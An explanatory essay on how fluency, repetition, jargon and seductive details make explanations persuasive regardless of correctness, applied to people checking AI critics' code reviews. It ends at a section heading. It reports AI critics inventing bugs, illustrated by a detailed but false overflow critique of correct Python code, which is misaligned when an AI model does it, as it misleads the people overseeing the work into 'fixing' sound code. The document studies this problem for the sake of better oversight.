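# Fluency, seductive details and explanations that persuade without being correct

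## What it means to confirm a flaw

People often judge an explanation by qualities that have little to do with whether it is correct. Psychologists have run experiments on these qualities since the 1970s. One is processing fluency, or how easy something feels to read, see, recall or understand. Others are interesting but irrelevant details, technical vocabulary, and references to a deeper mechanism, such as brain activity in an account of behaviour. Each can make readers more willing to believe an explanation, true or false, although several of the effects shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

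The same research is now relevant to how people check the work of artificial intelligence. AI systems write code and reports faster than anyone can read them closely, so developers have built AI critics, which are models that look for flaws in a piece of work, often another model's, and explain what they find. The explanation is called a critique, and the person who reads it and decides whether the flaw is real is called the evaluator. The evaluator may understand the work less well than either the model that produced it or the critic.

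Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe this arrangement at OpenAI, where by October 2025 an AI code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) a day from outside the company. They want the reviewer to comment only where a comment is worth an engineer's attention, and they express its value as

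P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

where P is a probability. The last term depends heavily on the evaluator. An engineer who sees that the comment is wrong loses a few minutes. An engineer who does not see it alters a program that had nothing the matter with it, and goes away believing that it did. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure measures how often people acted on comments, and an engineer who "repaired" sound code on the reviewer's advice would count towards it like any other.

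Critics sometimes report flaws that do not exist. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work in which critics invented bugs in code, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which an AI reviewer's individual criticisms of scientific papers were correct less often than those in the top-rated human review. A false critique claims a flaw that is not in the work. A false confirmation occurs when an evaluator accepts a false critique as having shown a real flaw.

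### The parts of a critique

A critique can have three parts. The claim is that a particular flaw exists in a particular place. The explanation covers how the flaw arises and what harm it does. The evidence is anything the evaluator can check without taking the critic's word, such as an input that makes the program fail, a passage in a cited document or a calculation to redo. Every critique has a claim, and many have an explanation. Evidence is the part most often missing, and a long explanation can make its absence hard to notice.

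The philosopher Mayes (2010), in *Argument-Explanation Complementarity and the Structure of Informal Reasoning*, separates explanation from evidence by the question each answers. Suppose someone says that a dog has a broken leg. A listener who doubts it will ask "How do you know?", and a good answer is that the dog will not put any weight on the leg. A listener who believes it will ask "How did it happen?", and a good answer is that a car hit the dog. This second answer does not help the doubter, because an explanation takes its conclusion for granted and supplies a cause, so it adds no evidence that the conclusion is true. Hahn and Tešić, in *Argument and Explanation*, also treat the two as closely related but distinct.

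Mayes warns that people can recognise reasoning without noticing whether it is an argument or an explanation. The example, which Mayes calls "an explanation trying to do an argument's work," is a short case against the minimum wage. The case is that employers respond to a higher minimum by dismissing some of their lowest-paid staff and working the rest harder, so the law hurts the people it was meant to help. Readers with no view on the matter may find this persuasive, but anyone who doubts that minimum wages cost jobs has just as much reason to doubt that employers respond by dismissing people. Only figures on wages and employment could settle the question.

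*Diagnosis, controversy, and technique* recounts how, in 1595, the physician Jacob Horst presented a golden tooth as an omen. The tooth was probably an ordinary one under a gold crown. The French writer Fontenelle later made the story famous and drew the lesson that people should make sure of a fact before looking for its cause.

An evaluator should still consider explanations. Mayes points out that people reasonably hesitate over strong evidence when they cannot see how the thing could have happened, as a jury hesitates over a murder without a motive. An explanation can also show an evaluator where to look, and a precise one yields predictions to test. Coherence would be a fair sign of truth if critics usually explained real flaws coherently and imaginary ones poorly, but the sign weakens as that difference shrinks. A model trained on a great deal of text about bugs can draw on it to write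 a coherent account of a bug, even one that the program it is reviewing does not have.

### A correct program and a false critique

Binary search makes a convenient example, because it is short and because its most famous bug is real in one programming language and absent in another. The algorithm finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. In Python:

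```python
def binary_search(a, key):
    lo, hi = 0, len(a) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if a[mid] < key:
            lo = mid + 1
        elif a[mid] > key:
            hi = mid - 1
        else:
            return mid
    return -1
```

With ordinary Python integers this program is correct. Suppose that an AI critic reviews it and writes one line:

> The midpoint calculation can overflow and produce a negative index.

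Or suppose that the critic makes the same claim at length:

> The midpoint calculation has a critical integer overflow bug. When `lo` and `hi` are both large, their sum exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The carry sets the sign bit, so the sum wraps round to a negative number, and halving it leaves it negative. The next line uses that number as an index and reads outside the array. Java's standard library had this bug for about nine years before it broke a user's program. With `lo = hi = 2147483647`, the midpoint evaluates to −1. Replacing the line with `mid = lo + (hi - lo) // 2` would fix this.

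The history in the longer version is accurate. Bloch, who wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, gave a first-hand account in *Extra, Extra* (2006). His code computed the midpoint as `(low + high) / 2`, as did the version in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, which Bentley had proved correct and tested. If the sum exceeds 2³¹ − 1, the largest value a Java `int` can hold, it becomes negative, stays negative when halved, and the program stops with an out-of-bounds error. This requires an array of at least 2³⁰ elements, about a billion. Arrays that large were inconceivable when Bentley wrote but common at Google by 2006. The critic recommends the same fix Bloch suggested, which is to add half the difference between the bounds to the lower bound.

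Python integers don't overflow, because they grow to whatever size the result requires, as note.nkmk.me's *Integer (int) has no max limit in Python 3* explains. If both bounds are 2³¹ − 1, for example, their sum is 4,294,967,294. Signed 32-bit arithmetic stores that as −2, which gives a midpoint of −1. Python keeps the full sum and halves it to 2,147,483,647, the correct midpoint. The critic is also wrong about the out-of-range access, because even a midpoint of −1 would not cause one in a non-empty Python list, where index −1 refers to the last element.

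Whether the line has a bug therefore depends on the type of integer as well as the formula. After Bloch's post, programmers argued over whether to blame the algorithm or the data type, as *a survey of binary search* records. The same Python line could overflow if `lo` and `hi` were 32-bit integers from the numerical library NumPy. To confirm the flaw, an evaluator has to find out which integers this program uses.

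Most of the longer critique does not help an evaluator check whether the program has the flaw. Its explanation of overflow is correct, but an evaluator could follow every step, confirm that it matches Bloch's post, and still know nothing about the program under review. The sentence that gives a value for the midpoint is more useful, because anyone can run the calculation in Python and get 2147483647 instead of the −1 the critic predicted. Testing the whole function is nearly as easy. Python's `range` can stand in for a sorted list of four billion numbers without storing them, and `binary_search(range(2**32), 2**32 - 1)` returns the correct position.

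An evaluator who accepts the critique without checking it will probably never find out that it was wrong. The recommended line gives the same midpoint as the original for every pair of Python integers, so the tests pass before and after the change, and the evaluator remembers it as the fix for a serious bug.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

A single false confirmation does not show whether an evaluator is bad at telling true critiques from false ones or just inclined to accept critiques. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it for human oversight of AI. The theory assumes that each critique leaves the evaluator with an impression of some strength, and that the evaluator accepts the critique when the impression passes a threshold.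 True critiques leave stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, so with any threshold the evaluator will accept some false critiques or reject some true ones.

Two proportions describe the outcome. The hit rate is the share of true critiques that the evaluator accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of false critiques that the evaluator accepts, or in other words the rate of false confirmation. (Software engineers often use "false alarm" for the mistaken report itself, as Trębacz and colleagues do. In signal detection theory the false alarm is the evaluator's.) Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

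d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′, is discrimination, or how far apart true and false critiques lie in the evaluator's impressions. A d′ of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell them apart. The second measure, c, locates the threshold. When c is 0, the threshold favours neither answer. The evaluator leans towards accepting when c is negative and towards rejecting when it is positive. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

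In an invented example, one group of evaluators judges one-line versions of 100 true and 100 false critiques, and a similar group judges elaborate versions of the same critiques. The first group accepts 80% of the true critiques and 20% of the false ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. The second group accepts 90% of the true critiques and 36% of the false ones. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.36) is −0.36, d′ is 1.64 and c is −0.46.

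| | One-line critiques | Elaborate critiques |
|---|---|---|
| True critiques accepted | 80% | 90% |
| False critiques accepted | 20% | 36% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Threshold, c | 0 | −0.46 |
| All critiques accepted | 50% | 63% |
| Accepted critiques that are false | 20% | 29% |

The elaboration made evaluators more likely to accept any critique, without making them better at telling true ones from false ones. A researcher who tested only true critiques would have seen acceptance rise from 80% to 90% and recorded an improvement. The harm grows when true critiques are scarce. If only one critique in five is true, half of the one-line critiques that these evaluators accept are false, compared with 62% of the elaborate ones.

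A lower threshold is not always a mistake. The elaborate critiques led to ten more real flaws found and sixteen more false confirmations, which might be a good trade for software in a medical device. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that radiologists learned to read every image once with a lenient threshold and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one. Those radiologists chose their thresholds, but an evaluator whose threshold moves because a critique is well written has not chosen the change and may not notice it.

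The share of correct answers is a poor substitute for these two measures. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) compares two people in a memory test, one with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the other with 98% and 50%. They score 84% and 74% correct, yet d′ is 2.0 for both, and they differ only in how readily they say yes. The calculation assumes that both sets of impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal spread is often doubtful and that plain yes-or-no answers cannot test it. Small differences in d′, like the 0.04 in the table, therefore deserve no weight.

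In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others explored the evidence with AI help but no recommendation. Recommendations lowered c, the threshold for saying that a theme was present, by 0.19 without an explanation and by 0.34 with one. Exploration without a recommendation caused no significant shift, and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller add that experts were as susceptible as novices, but their evidence for this is limited. The participants were lay people, and the analysis found that knowledge of the task predicted d′ but did not predict c. The task was also a word puzzle, whereas a critique involves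 judging someone else's work.

Elaboration can also lower the threshold for calling something a flaw, at least when the overseer is an AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of them with a planted error, and varied how thoroughly the accompanying account claimed to have verified the choice. The evidence against the bad choices was always visible, and the models caught more than 99% of the errors whatever the account. But longer accounts made some models reject more of the good recommendations. In the most susceptible model, these wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in the three open-weight models and was very small in the two frontier ones. A single accuracy score would have fallen without showing that the models missed no more errors than before.

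## Ease of reading taken as a sign of truth, from the 1970s

In the 1970s, psychologists found that repetition alone makes people more likely to call a statement true. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and were plausible but too obscure for most students to know, such as the claim that basketball became an Olympic sport in 1925. The students rated three lists, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared on every list, and the other forty were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others did not change. Repetition raised the ratings of both true and false statements.

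Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and many later studies have confirmed it. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined the studies published up to 2006. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations when they compared a statement's later rating with its earlier one, and about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Small studies in this field tend to report larger effects, which suggests that researchers left some weaker results unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a normal distribution, this means a repeated statement gets a higher truth rating than a new one in about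 60% of random pairings.

The effect depends a good deal on what people do when they first encounter a statement. It was 0.47 in studies where they only read or heard the statement and 0.42 where they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was. Where they had to judge whether it was true, the effect was only 0.10, although this protection seems to wear off after about two days. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but telling people that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average. The few studies that used only a label such as "disputed" found no reliable benefit. These are mostly comparisons between studies that also differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than experiments that vary one feature at a time.

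People believe a statement more as they see it more often, with diminishing returns. In experiments that showed trivia statements up to 27 times, truth ratings kept rising, but the largest increase came when people saw a statement for the second time.

### How ease could pass for truth

Hasher and colleagues concluded that people use frequency itself as a criterion of truth. Most psychologists came to prefer processing fluency as the explanation. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists the tests people apply to a claim: whether it fits with other things they know, is consistent and plausible, has evidence behind it, is accepted by other people, and comes from a credible source. Ease of processing is a rough substitute for several of these tests. A claim that fits with existing knowledge is easy to take in, a muddled argument is hard to follow, and a claim that many people accept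 will probably sound familiar.

But ease has other causes too. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) explains how the mistake happens. People read a claim more quickly the second time, which feels easier. They are more sensitive to such feelings than to where they come from, so they attribute the ease to the claim itself instead of their earlier reading, and take it as a sign that the claim is right.

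*Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024) found in four experiments with 773 people that repeating a trivia statement also made participants more likely to think they had known it before the experiment began. Studies of repetition usually ask whether the statement is true. Stump notes that people also tend to be more confident in their judgment of a statement they have encountered before.

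If this account is right, anything that makes a statement easier to read should make it seem truer, and the effect should shrink when people realise where the ease comes from.

### Colour contrast and rhyme

Colour offers a clean test because it can make a sentence easier to read without changing its wording or repeating it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which stood out well, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance.

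The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations or roughly a quarter of what Dechêne and colleagues found for repetition, and it may be smaller still. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on a 2008 experiment in which a sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read colours had made statements seem truer. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier. But neither the contrast nor the sudden switch changed how often people judged statements true. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had believed.

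This is awkward for the fluency account, because colour is the manipulation that best isolates ease. Colour may change ease much less than repetition does, and a fair comparison would need both to make reading easier by the same amount. Alternatively, repetition may work partly through something other than ease. According to the referential theory, which Ye and colleagues discuss alongside fluency, reading a statement activates the ideas it mentions in memory and strengthens the links between them, so the statement later seems coherent. Ease would then accompany belief without being its only cause. The evidence that repetition raises belief is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ease is the reason.

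Ease may also matter only by comparison. A photograph that relates to a claim without proving it can make the claim seem truer when people also see other claims with unrelated photographs or none. The effect disappeared when each person saw only one kind of display. A text in which every sentence is equally clear might therefore gain less credibility from its clarity than the classic experiments suggest.

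Rhyme gives the same result in a form closer to ordinary writing. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) described how American students rated "opposites attract" as more accurate than an unfamiliar sentence making the same claim, even though an equally familiar proverb, "birds of a feather flock together", contradicts it. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* observes that people might sensibly reason that a familiar saying has lasted because it holds some truth. To rule this out, the two researchers collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming aphorisms and replaced the last word of each with a synonym that did not rhyme. For example, "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches".

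McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) reported in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* that people judged rhyming versions of aphorisms to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. As the fluency account predicts, the advantage shrank when the researchers told participants to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning. Warnings have been less effective against repetition. In a 1979 study, participants still rated repeated statements as truer after hearing that they were no more likely to be true. Perhaps rhyme is easier to discount because readers can notice it, while they can't tell how much repetition has helped them process a sentence.

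### Ease as a learned and often valid cue

One view is that people rely on ease because experience has taught them that easy statements are usually true. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this by trying to teach people the opposite. In the first of three experiments, people judged statements truer when they were made easier to process, which is the usual result. The second began with a learning phase in which easy statements tended to be false and difficult ones true, and afterwards participants trusted difficult statements more. In the third, participants learned to associate ease with falsehood from statements that varied in colour contrast, and then distrusted statements that were easy because they had seen them before.

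The third result matters most for the theory because it implies that people learn about ease in general, not just about colours. But it has not held up consistently. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, also taught people to link ease with falsehood. People learned this link less easily from repetition than from colour contrast, and what they learned from contrast did not carry over to repeated statements. A few minutes of training may be too little to undo a lifetime in which familiar statements were mostly true, or people may treat ease from repetition and ease from contrast as different things.

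Whether ease is a useful sign of truth depends on how often false statements also feel easy. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the statements a person meets are true, and that 40% of the true ones feel easy but only 20% of the false ones do. Out of 100 statements, 24 true ones and 8 false ones feel easy, so an easy statement is true 75% of the time and trusting ease is reasonable. If someone then repeats or polishes the false statements until 40% of them feel easy too, 24 true statements and 16 false ones feel easy. An easy statement is now true 60% of the time, the same as a statement picked at random.

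In the illusory truth experiments, researchers create this second situation on purpose by choosing which statements to repeat without regard to whether they are true. Participants apply a rule that may work well elsewhere. It helps the reader of a critique only if the critic finds true flaws easier to describe clearly than false ones.

### Whether knowledge protects

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made people more likely to accept false statements even when they knew the right answer. For example, it made people more likely to accept that a sari is the short skirt worn by Scots, even if they could correctly name the kilt if asked. Researchers had assumed for decades that the effect was confined to statements whose truth people could not judge for themselves.

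Fazio and colleagues then compared two mathematical models of how people reach such an answer. Each has three probabilities. K is the chance that a person retrieves the right answer from memory, F is the chance that ease leads them to say "true", and G is the chance that they guess "true" when neither memory nor ease settles the answer.

In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and fall back on ease only if they find nothing. They accept a true statement with probability K + (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G. For a false statement the first term drops out, because anyone who retrieves the answer rejects it. In the fluency-first model, ease can settle the matter before people consult their memory at all. They accept a true statement with probability F + (1 − F)K + (1 − F)(1 − K)G, and for a false one the middle term with K alone drops out. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the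 hit rate gives

knowledge first: hits − false alarms = K

fluency first: hits − false alarms = (1 − F)K

Repetition raises F, the probability that people rely on fluency. In the knowledge-first model, this makes people say "true" more often but doesn't change the gap between hits and false alarms. In the fluency-first model, it narrows the gap, so people become worse at telling true from false. Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the fluency-first model but not the knowledge-first one.

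Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, found a weakness in that comparison, which assumed that people know "known" truths and "known" falsehoods equally well. When they reanalysed the 2015 data without this assumption, the knowledge-first model fitted too. K was 0.68 for known truths but only 0.26 for known falsehoods, which means that many of the falsehoods were not very well known.

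Schmidt and Heck also ran three new experiments, with 170, 208 and 240 German speakers. They told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false. The first two experiments did not clearly distinguish between the models. The third, which paid the most for correct answers, favoured the fluency-first model. These are the third experiment's results for known statements, among people told that three in four statements were true. The last two rows give d′ and c, calculated from the group averages, with acceptance of a true statement counted as a hit.

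| | New statements | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Known truths accepted | 80.8% | 87.4% |
| Known falsehoods accepted | 29.2% | 43.9% |
| Hits minus false alarms | 51.6 points | 43.5 points |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Threshold, c | −0.16 | −0.50 |

The gap between hits and false alarms narrowed by eight points, as the fluency-first model predicts. But d′ fell only slightly, while the threshold dropped considerably. The two measures give different results because, in the models, a person either knows the answer or does not, whereas in signal detection theory every statement leaves an impression of some strength. It is therefore still unclear whether repetition damages discrimination or mainly lowers the threshold. In either case, people accepted far more falsehoods that they had a good chance of recognising, even with money at stake. Among those who had heard that only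 one statement in four was true, the rise was smaller, from 19.2% to 25.3%.

Very secure knowledge may offer more protection against the illusory truth effect. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, pointed out that Fazio and colleagues had counted a falsehood as known if 60% of people in earlier testing got it right. Their first experiment, with 198 people, added plainly implausible falsehoods. Repetition raised acceptance of these by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements, and the knowledge-first model fitted best. In a second experiment, participants saw a clue before each statement. For instance, they might see that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not, then read that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. Helpful clues made people much better at separating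 true statements from false ones, but the overall repetition effect stayed about the same size.

Repetition can make even absurd claims seem slightly truer. After five exposures, people rated statements such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" as somewhat truer than new statements of the same kind, though they still rated them all as more false than true. About half of the participants showed no effect or the opposite one. Knowledge keeps belief in such claims low but does not reliably stop repetition from raising it.

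### Fluent lecturers

Ease can also mislead people about how much they have learned. In a 1973 demonstration, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to play "Dr Myron L. Fox", a supposed authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. *The Doctor Fox Lecture* describes how they coached him to speak on game theory in the training of doctors with charm, humour, double talk, invented words and contradictory statements. The 55 people who saw the talk, live or on film, were mostly psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, and most of their comments were favourable.

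The demonstration proves less than its fame suggests. There was no sound lecture for comparison, and nobody tested what the audience had learned. Ease can't be the whole explanation either, since jargon makes a talk harder to follow but can still satisfy listeners. The actor was also warm and funny and came with impressive credentials, any of which could have won over the audience.

In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) tested whether students learn more from a smoothly delivered lecture or only expect to. Students watched one of two short videos in which an instructor used the same script to explain why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, she slumped over her notes, spoke haltingly and often looked away. Students who watched the smooth version expected to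 remember more, but they did no better than the others on a test a few minutes later.

The delivery changed how well taught the students felt, but they learned about the same amount either way. Doctor Fox's audience might have confused feeling well taught with learning. A student who relied on that feeling would stop studying too soon.

### Difficult type as a remedy

Alter and colleagues (2007) tested whether people think more carefully when text is harder to read. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. One concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Forty Princeton students took the test, half of them in a clear font and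 half in small grey type that was hard to read. In the clear font, 90% got at least one question wrong, compared with 35% in the difficult one. They proposed that difficulty acts as a warning, which prompts people to check their first answer.

The remedy was appealing because it cost nothing and needed no training, but it failed in larger tests. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that other researchers had trouble reproducing the result. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, involving more than 7,000 people in all. The font made no difference to how many problems people solved. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit among people of higher or lower ability, in different settings, or with different ways of presenting the questions. Difficult type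 slowed people down slightly, but they apparently spent the extra time reading the words.

As *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* observes, the studies of hard-to-read type measured only accuracy, so they could have missed a change in how readily people accept arguments. Hard-to-read type might simply make people reject more arguments, good or bad, which would look like better reasoning in a test where most of the arguments were bad.

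## Interesting but irrelevant details, from the 1980s

Writers often add an anecdote or a surprising fact to hold a reader's attention. Education researchers call such an addition a seductive detail when it is interesting and related to the topic but irrelevant to the point of the explanation. In 1913, the philosopher John Dewey cautioned teachers against adding interesting material just to liven up a dull subject. Experiments since the late 1980s suggest that people who read seductive details learn less of the rest of the material, on average, which researchers call the seductive details effect.

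Garner, Gillingham and White (1989), in *Effects of 'Seductive Details' on Macroprocessing and Microprocessing in Adults and Children*, gave twenty adults a three-paragraph text on differences among insects. Half of them read a version with an extra sentence in each paragraph. For example, a paragraph on whether insects live alone or in families also described how a click beetle clicks as it flips itself right side up. The researchers then asked for "just the really important information". The results are usually summarized as 93% for the plain text and 43% for the text with details. These figures fit the share of main ideas recalled. Ten readers could have listed three main ideas each, or 30 in total, and 28 and 13 out of 30 are 93% and 43%. *Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) describes the figures as the share of participants who gave all the main ideas, but 93% of ten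 people is not a whole number.

Readers of the longer version often listed the details as important, which suggests they had misjudged what the text was about. But the evidence was thin. Johnston's *Effects of Seductive and Boring Details on Readers' Comprehension of Explanatory Texts* (2002) notes that the same adults did no worse on a test of finer points about the insects, and that the loss of main ideas did not recur in a second experiment with seventh graders. The extra sentences also made a 162-word text more than 30% longer, so readers may have remembered less simply because they had more to read.

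The best-known experiments used a text of about 550 words on how lightning forms. It described a chain of causes in which warm moist air rises, water vapour condenses into a cloud, air currents inside the cloud build up electrical charge, and the charge rushes between the cloud and the ground. The seductive details, about 150 words, concerned the effects of lightning. *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt* (Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel, 2023) used a version of the material that included a photograph of a beach with a caption calling swimmers "sitting ducks" for lightning.

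In each of four experiments in *How seductive details do their damage* (Harp and Mayer, 1998), students who read seductive details recalled significantly fewer main ideas. They also thought of fewer solutions to transfer problems, which test whether people can apply an explanation to a new question.

*Cognitive Constraints on Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, Heiser and Lonn, 2001) reports a later experiment in which 78 students watched a 140-second animation about lightning, with or without six irrelevant sentences in the narration. Students who heard the extra sentences recalled an average of 3.76 of the eight key ideas, compared with 5.07 for the others. On transfer questions, such as how to decrease the intensity of lightning, they gave an average of 3.05 acceptable answers, compared with 3.95.

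### Three ways a detail could do harm

Harp and Mayer considered three explanations. The first, distraction, is that the details draw attention away from the important material. The second, disruption, is that they interrupt the chain of reasoning, so the reader fails to connect one step with the next. The third, diversion, is that they call up the wrong background knowledge. Someone who has just read about swimmers and lightning may decide that the text is about the effects of lightning, and then try to fit the explanation of how lightning forms into that theme.

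Each explanation suggests a remedy. If details distract, highlighting the main ideas or telling students in advance what they need to learn should help, and if details break the chain, numbering the steps should help. Harp and Mayer tried these remedies in their first three experiments, and none reduced the loss. In the fourth, putting the details at the beginning made the loss worse, and putting them at the end reduced it. Harp and Mayer concluded that diversion was responsible, because details that come first can set the theme for everything that follows.

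The most telling part of this evidence is that details at the beginning did more harm than details scattered through the chain of causes, even though they do not interrupt it. The results for details at the end are less informative, because all three explanations predict little damage once the student has read the rest. The failed remedies are also weaker evidence, because a remedy can fail by being too weak. Mayer and colleagues later found a similar pattern with 32 students and six short video clips of storms. Students who saw the clips before the lesson scored 2.94 on transfer, compared with 4.38 for those who saw them afterwards, although recall did not differ significantly.

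Johnston doubts that the three explanations are rivals. People can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so a reader who holds on to a detail in case the author returns to it may have to let go of a main idea. That reader then pays less attention to the main idea, is less likely to connect it with the next one, and may start to organise the text around the detail.

Two recent experiments tried to distinguish between the explanations by telling readers how the details related to the rest of the text. Kienitz and colleagues gave about 250 people six and a half minutes to study the lightning material. Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals*, gave 195 students a text on how coral reefs form, with details about the uses of coral. For each experiment, the table shows average scores on the test where readers given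 the details scored lower.

| | Lightning: recall, out of 9 | Coral reefs: transfer, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 2.56 | 2.90 |
| Details, no notice | 1.77 | 1.82 |
| Details, with notice of a separate topic | 2.09 | 2.96 |
| Details, with notice that they were irrelevant | 2.48 | 2.40 |

In the lightning experiment, readers who knew that the details were irrelevant did about as well as readers who never saw them. The informed readers also reported spending a smaller share of their time on the details. Kienitz and colleagues concluded that irrelevant details do harm by diversion, when readers mistakenly think the details matter. A notice that the details belonged to a separate topic should have prevented disruption, but it did not significantly improve recall. However, that comparison had only an estimated 37% chance of detecting a real difference.

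In the coral experiment, the same kind of notice was enough to remove the loss, and adding that the details were irrelevant did not help further. The details reduced only recall in the first experiment and only transfer in the second. Together, the experiments suggest that readers cope better when they know how a detail relates to the main point, but they do not establish why.

### How large and how reliable the loss is

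Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, mostly found average losses of between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. Tislar and Steelman summarise both. Rey (2012) covered 39 studies and found a loss of 0.30 standard deviations in recall and 0.48 in transfer. Sundararajan and Adesope (2020) covered 58 papers with 7,521 participants. They found a loss of 0.37 in studies that measured only recall and 0.41 in those that measured both recall and transfer, but no significant loss in the six results for transfer alone. But only 11 of Rey's 39 studies clearly supported the effect, while 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it.

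Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the material. In Rey's analysis, irrelevant illustrations reduced recall by 0.95 standard deviations and irrelevant text by 0.27. The loss was larger when students had limited time. Australian Catholic University's *Seductive details* also reports a larger loss on paper than on screen, when students could not control the pace, and when details were frequent or in the same medium as the lesson. Most of the lessons lasted only six to twelve minutes, according to Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020). People who can take their time and reread a passage may therefore lose less than the average in these studies.

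*Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 177 results from 50 studies, estimated a smaller loss of 0.16 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a learner without the details would outscore one with them in about 55% of random pairings, compared with 61% for a loss of 0.41. The analysis attributed the loss mainly to extraneous cognitive load, the mental effort learners spend coping with a lesson's design. Neither Kienitz and colleagues nor Wesenberg and colleagues found significant evidence in their experiments that the details reduced learning through this load.

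Length is another possible cause, because most early studies compared a text with a longer version of itself. Johnston controlled for this by writing boring details with the same number of words as the seductive ones. In the lightning text, one seductive detail was about launching metal rockets into storm clouds, and one boring detail was that skyscrapers are the tallest objects in cities. Among 122 students, recall of the core content was highest with the plain text, lower with the boring details and lowest with the seductive details. Extra length and extra interest therefore each reduced recall. Students with the seductive details also spent less time reading the core content, as the distraction explanation predicts.

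Tislar and Steelman matched their irrelevant details for reading level as well as length, and found that the details did not consistently lower scores among undergraduates studying plate tectonics. Scores fell only among students who had received a list of learning objectives, although these students should have known best what to ignore. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, since each group had only 16 to 22 people and the average score on the main test was 9 out of 10.

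Seductive details can also help. In *Testing the seductive details effect* (2021), students who read a longer seductive text did better on transfer than those who read a shorter one or none. One possible reason is that interest itself helps learning. In the coral experiment, the details made students more interested in the material, and more interested students scored higher, which offset part of the harm. The balance between this benefit and the harm could vary from lesson to lesson, which would help explain the mixed results.

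### From learning to belief

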